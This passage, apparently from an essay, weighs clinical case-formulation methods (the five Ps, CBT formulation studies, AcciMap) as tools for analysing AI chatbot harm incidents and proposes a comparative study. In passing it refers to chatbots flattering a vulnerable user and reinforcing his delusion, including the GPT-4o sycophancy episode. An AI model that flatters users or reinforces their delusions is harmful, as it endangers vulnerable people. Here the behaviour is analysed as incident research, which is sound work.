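In *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005) gave the same case to 115 mental health practitioners at training workshops. They compared the practitioners' formulations with one by Judith Beck, who had devised the diagram the practitioners were using. The practitioners mostly agreed with her and with one another on the descriptive parts, but agreed less on entries that required more theory. Between 7% and 73% of them matched Beck's formulation, depending on the item. Only 44% of the formulations were rated at least "good enough", although more experienced and accredited practitioners did better.

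In *Rate of Agreement Between Clinicians on the Content of a Cognitive Formulation*, Dudley, Park and colleagues (2010) showed 82 clinicians a video of a person with delusional beliefs and compared their formulations with a benchmark written by three experts. Agreement was about 92% on visible behaviour but lower on core beliefs and assumptions.

People can make mistakes even when describing a case, usually by leaving things out. In one of the older studies that Flinn and colleagues review, clinicians listed a patient's problems after hearing part of a therapy session. Nearly all the clinicians noticed certain problems, but only 13% noticed others.

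*Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues, 2019) measures more directly how much two formulations have in common. Experienced clinicians listened to recorded interviews and independently wrote short formulations in ordinary words. Raters then rated the similarity of pairs of formulations from 1 to 7, without knowing whether both concerned the same patient. A score of 4 meant that half the phrases were similar. Pairs about the same patient averaged 4.6, against 1.9 for pairs about different patients.

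Sørbye and colleagues emphasise how well the raters agreed (an intraclass correlation of 0.82), which shows that people can judge similarity reliably. The similarity scores are better evidence of how far the clinicians agreed, and they show that somewhat more than half of what the clinicians wrote about a patient was shared. The average score was 3.9 for the psychological mechanism and 4.8 for predisposing life events. Sørbye and colleagues had expected life events to be hard to agree on, but the score may have been higher because patients had described those events in the interview.

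None of the five Ps is therefore purely described or purely inferred. In Martin's case, the division looks like this:

| Heading | What the record can show | What the analyst has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting problem | He wrote about a mission on 11 March | He believed it |
| Predisposing | His father had a psychotic illness | This made Martin more vulnerable |
| Precipitating | He lost his job on 2 March | The loss helped to set off the delusion |
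| Perpetuating | The replies added detail to the mission | The belief would have faded sooner without them |
| Protective | His sister rang a doctor | He would have come to more harm if she hadn't |

Identifying the presenting problem takes the least inference, and identifying the perpetuating factors probably takes the most, since the analyst has to imagine how the following weeks would have gone without them. This is awkward because perpetuating factors are the main thing the five Ps add to other methods, and the part experts value most. In Spencer's poll of 78 specialists in therapy for psychosis, more than 80% endorsed eight items as essential to a formulation, and seven of them were perpetuating factors. But specialists who agree that a heading is essential may still disagree about what to write under it for a particular patient.

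Martin's grid had separate ratings for whether each factor was present and whether it contributed. The clinical results suggest that two analysts would often agree on the first rating and differ on the second. Similarly, the coders of AI incidents involving children agreed slightly more on the harm than on the failure behind it.

### The studies closest to the five Ps

Only two of the 32 studies in Spencer's review used the four Ps. One of them, by Hartley and colleagues (2016), had one of the lowest scores in the review. Fifty staff from psychiatric wards, including psychologists, nurses and occupational therapists, read a fictional case history of a patient with psychosis, watched a 17-minute video, and filled in a template with predisposing, precipitating and maintaining factors. Two researchers scored the templates against a benchmark written by four clinical psychologists, giving two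 points for a matching theme and one for a vague match. The average score was 31.3 out of 144, or about 22%.

Staff lost points for whatever they left out, so that figure isn't percentage agreement in the usual sense. A maximum of 144 points implies a benchmark of about 72 items, and somebody who correctly wrote down 15 of them would have scored 21%. The staff's formulations may have been short, as Spencer's specialists recommend, rather than mistaken. A company would still worry that each analyst had found only a small part of what the experts saw. The score also doesn't show whether the staff all found the same part.

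The second study is more encouraging, although it doesn't measure agreement between clinicians. Kendjelic and Eells (2007) randomly assigned 43 clinicians and students at an outpatient clinic to receive either two hours of training in formulation or none. *Developing Psychoanalytic Case Conceptualization Skills* describes the training as based on the five Ps, while Spencer infers that it used four. Coders who did not know who had been trained then assessed the formulations participants wrote about their own new patients.

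The 20 trained clinicians wrote much better formulations, by 1.56 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average trained clinician did better than about 94% of the untrained ones. The trained group more often named precipitating factors, predisposing factors and a mechanism linking them to the patient's difficulties. The untrained group mostly summarised the facts. Apart from problems with relationships, no kind of inferred information appeared in more than 10% of their formulations.

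Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because the trainers taught people to include certain things and the coders then gave credit for including them. A formulation can also be elaborate and precise but wrong. Still, omission is a common fault, and two hours of training is a quick remedy. According to Spencer's summary of *Evaluating the Content and Quality of CBT Case Conceptualisations* (Haarhoff, Flett and Gibson, 2011), the 26 newly trained therapists in that study tended to leave protective, biological and social factors out of their explanations. A template with a "protective" heading would at least have prompted them to look for protective factors.

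The evidence doesn't support Spencer's cautious conclusion that formulations without a built-in theory, such as the four Ps, are more reliable than others. The conclusion depends on an average kappa of 0.86 from Kendjelic and Eells, which measures how closely three coders agreed about what a formulation contained. The clinicians had written about different patients, so the study couldn't show whether they would agree about the same patient. In Hartley's study, where everybody formulated the same patient, agreement was 22%.

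### Agreeing is not the same as being right

A benchmark shows what experts think, and experts can share a mistake. A better check is whether a formulation predicts anything. Spencer describes a small 2007 study in which Mumma and Mooney tested this. A trainee and an expert watched an interview with the same patient, and each predicted which of the patient's beliefs would go with which kinds of distress. The patient then filled in questionnaires every day for 81 days.

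The beliefs the two clinicians identified rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.78, but the expert's formulation explained 46% of the daily variation in distress and the trainee's explained 23%. This was one patient, and the expert was one of the researchers, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result shows that two people can agree quite well even when one has a much better explanation.

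Analysts of chatbot harms could use the same method. If short sleep kept Martin's belief going, his messages should have sounded more certain after short nights than after longer ones. An analyst could write down that prediction before reading the later part of the transcript, but would need a record of his sleep from a watch or phone to test it.

### Do patients do better?

Therapists write formulations to help patients, so the most important evidence is whether patients improve. Spencer looked for this improvement in the ACTION trial, which involved 74 people with schizophrenia or related disorders who had chosen not to take antipsychotic drugs. Half were randomly assigned to receive cognitive behavioural therapy as well as their usual care. In at least one of the first four sessions, 12 of the 37 people in therapy had worked on a "longitudinal" formulation, which covers how their problems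 began.

Spencer estimates that after 18 months, therapy had lowered symptom scores (on a scale from 30 to 210) by 6.5 points for patients who received this early formulation and by 15.3 points for those who did not. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but she reads the difference as a tentative sign that going into a patient's history too soon may make therapy less effective.

The 6.5-point and 15.3-point estimates also seem to have been swapped. The confidence interval printed beside each estimate is centred on the other, and the standard errors and p-values match the intervals. It isn't clear which group did better, so the analysis is not evidence for or against early attention to predisposing and precipitating factors.

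Spencer could not test formulations of perpetuating factors, which would have been more relevant here, because 33 of the 37 patients received one and nothing measured at the start of the trial predicted which patients would.

The other studies she cites had mixed results. In a trial for people at high risk of psychosis, Flach and colleagues (2015) estimated that receiving a formulation lowered scores on a symptom measure by 23 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 44. An earlier study by Chadwick and colleagues found no link between formulation and outcome in therapy for psychosis. None of these researchers randomly assigned patients to the same therapy with or without a formulation, which would be the obvious way to test whether formulation helps.

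Formulation may help staff even if its effect on symptoms is unknown. Thompson, Haddock and colleagues (2026), in *Inter‐rater reliability of the Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale (TFQS)*, cite three reviews of formulation by whole teams on wards and in other services. Staff reported that they understood patients better and felt more compassion towards them, but the research varied in quality and few studies used validated outcome measures. An AI company might find that a formulation of Martin's case made its engineers take such users more seriously, but it would still have to count how many users came to harm afterwards.

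Another objection is that individual explanations may be unnecessary. Flinn and colleagues cite the psychologist G. Terence Wilson, who argued in 1996 that standard treatments from a manual work at least as well as therapy based on an individual formulation. He compared formulation to clinical judgement, which he considered fallible. Haarhoff and colleagues report the counterargument that comparing standard and individual treatment may be misguided, because a therapist has to fit even a standard treatment to the patient's particular symptoms.

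Wilson's argument may be stronger for AI products than for patients. A company could test every model on long conversations, check its safeguards on phones and review every change to a system prompt without first finding out why Martin fell ill. If a standard package like this prevents most harms, detailed formulations would be worth the effort mainly for the incidents it doesn't prevent. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the package, and carefully studying a few early cases is a reasonable way to do that.

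### Agreement among accident investigators

Accident investigators have the same difficulty. One of their methods, AcciMap, arranges the factors behind an accident in levels, from physical events up to outside bodies such as regulators, and joins them with arrows. In *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap*, Igene (2021) tried to make AcciMap more reliable for hospital computer errors by adding categories designed for healthcare. The older schemes he considered included the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human errors and the conditions behind them.

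NHS safety professionals used the standard and the modified method to analyse the case of a hospital patient who received an overdose of the drug Septra. They agreed less when they used the categories, especially on the contributing factors and the safety recommendations, although Igene had expected the categories to improve agreement. Their analyses with the categories also matched experts' analyses less well.

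Only three professionals used the standard method, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that more boxes produce more agreement. Flinn and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit when clinicians chose from ready-made lists. Martin's grid has sixteen boxes, and two analysts who both notice his short sleep could put it in different ones. A fair assessment would give one score for whether they named the same factor and another for whether they put it in the same box.

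Igene's findings suggest that a method can look more systematic and still produce less consistent results. His thesis offers no evidence about how much users of HFACS agree with one another, and we can't assume his findings apply to CAST, which has different steps.

### Why AI incidents may be harder

Clinicians in these studies usually formulated a patient's case without knowing what would happen to the patient. Incident analysts nearly always know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. After a death, a dark joke in a transcript looks like a warning, and a safeguard that nobody had thought of looks like an obvious omission.

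A company could reduce this hindsight by giving a second analyst Martin's messages up to 20 March, mixed with messages from nineteen heavy users who stayed well. She would pick out the users she thought were in danger and explain why. If she passed over Martin, the signs in his messages were less clear than they looked to the first analyst. If she picked him along with ten others, any safeguard based on the same signs would raise many false alarms.

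Thin public records can inflate agreement between analysts, because two people who have read only the same news story will probably repeat its explanation. Psychoanalysts have a good test for inflated agreement. In a 1993 study reviewed by Spencer, Caston and Martin asked four analysts to read transcripts of a patient's first five sessions and rate a series of statements about her. Four others rated the same statements without reading anything. If the two groups had agreed with each other as well as the readers agreed among themselves, the readers' agreement could have come from a stereotype of patients in general.

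On most subjects, the readers agreed better with one another, so they had learned something from the transcripts. But reading gave no clear advantage on the patient's inferred wishes. Something similar could easily happen with chatbot incidents. Many people could fill in half of Martin's grid from a headline, because they already know the story of a lonely user, a flattering chatbot and a missing safeguard.

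The third danger is that an analyst favours one theory. Flinn and colleagues suggest that clinicians disagree about inferred factors partly because they take mental shortcuts, such as anchoring (sticking too closely to a first impression) and availability (judging whatever comes to mind easily to be more likely). Since the GPT-4o episode, sycophancy comes to mind very easily. An analyst looking for it might read every agreeable reply as flattery and never check whether the chatbot was repeating its own earlier claims. That repetition seems to have been the stronger influence in the logs Mehta and colleagues studied.

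Hiring experts won't necessarily help. In Dudley's study, clinicians with more experience of cognitive therapy did better on the theoretical items, but those with more experience of psychosis agreed less with the benchmark. They may have noticed things the three experts missed, or relied on habit. In another study in Spencer's review, recognised experts on formulation wrote the best formulations, but trainees scored higher overall than therapists with at least ten years' practice.

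Using several analysts is more promising. When clinicians rated how far certain beliefs applied to a patient, the average reliability was 0.46 for a single judge and 0.76 for the pooled ratings of five. Pooling cancels out some individual quirks, which is why Flinn and colleagues warn that it can make a method look more reliable than it would be when used by one person. For a company that only wants a good answer, pooling is an advantage, though it can't correct a mistaken theory that all the analysts share. The analysts should write their formulations separately before they meet, or the first person to speak may anchor the rest.

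### A comparison worth running

A direct comparison would not take much work. Researchers could recruit 90 people who already investigate incidents and randomly assign 30 to use the five Ps, 30 to use CAST and 30 to record a single cause on a form. Everybody would receive a day's training and then work alone on the same six incidents, spending four hours on each. The analysis would take 2,160 hours in total, a little more than one person's working year.

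The incidents should include two sudden failures like Grok's changed prompt, two harms that built up over weeks like Martin's, and two involving automated decisions like the hospital algorithm. Engineers should create one incident in each pair by planting faults in a test system. The researchers would then know some of the true causes, as nobody does with a patient. For the real incidents, analysts would need full files, including logs and change records, and the clinical history of anyone who was hurt.

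To score agreement, coders would strip the headings from each report, so that they couldn't easily tell which method had produced it, and match its contents to one master list of factors. They would then calculate kappa within each group to measure how closely analysts agreed on which factors they named. In the five Ps group, they would also check whether analysts put the same factor under the same P.

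The single-cause form could score best on agreement. If all 30 analysts wrote "the user's illness", they would agree perfectly but might all have missed the fault in the chatbot. The preventive measures should therefore count for more than agreement. Each analyst would name the three measures she would take first, so that longer reports had no advantage. A panel of engineers and clinicians would judge whether each measure was specific enough to carry out and likely to have reduced the harm. Where an incident had a planted fault, engineers could apply the measure to the test system and rerun it, then try the measure on a new incident with a related fault.

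Analysts shouldn't rate the quality of their own formulations. Thompson and colleagues found that psychologists who ran team formulation sessions gave themselves an average of 22.8 out of 30 for quality, while an outside rater using a slightly different version of the scale gave 17.5. The panel would also need practice and clear criteria. Two trained raters in that study agreed very well on total scores, but their kappa on single items ranged from 0.21 to 0.84.

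Ten more analysts should see only a one-paragraph press summary of each incident, as in the psychoanalysts' test. If their answers match those of the analysts who had the full files, the methods are mostly leading analysts to repeat a familiar story.

The researchers should publish in advance what would count as success. A reasonable standard would be that analysts using the five Ps agree on which factors were present with a kappa of at least 0.60, and that their measures prevent more harm than the single-cause group's. The advantage should appear mainly in the two incidents that built up over weeks, because those have perpetuating factors to record. If the five Ps helped just as much with a prompt that somebody changed overnight, the benefit would probably come from answering more questions, and almost any checklist might do as well. A fourth group could use the London Protocol with an added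 question about what kept the harm going. If that group matched the five Ps group on the slow harms and was better at identifying the company's part in them, a company would have little reason to adopt the clinical scheme.
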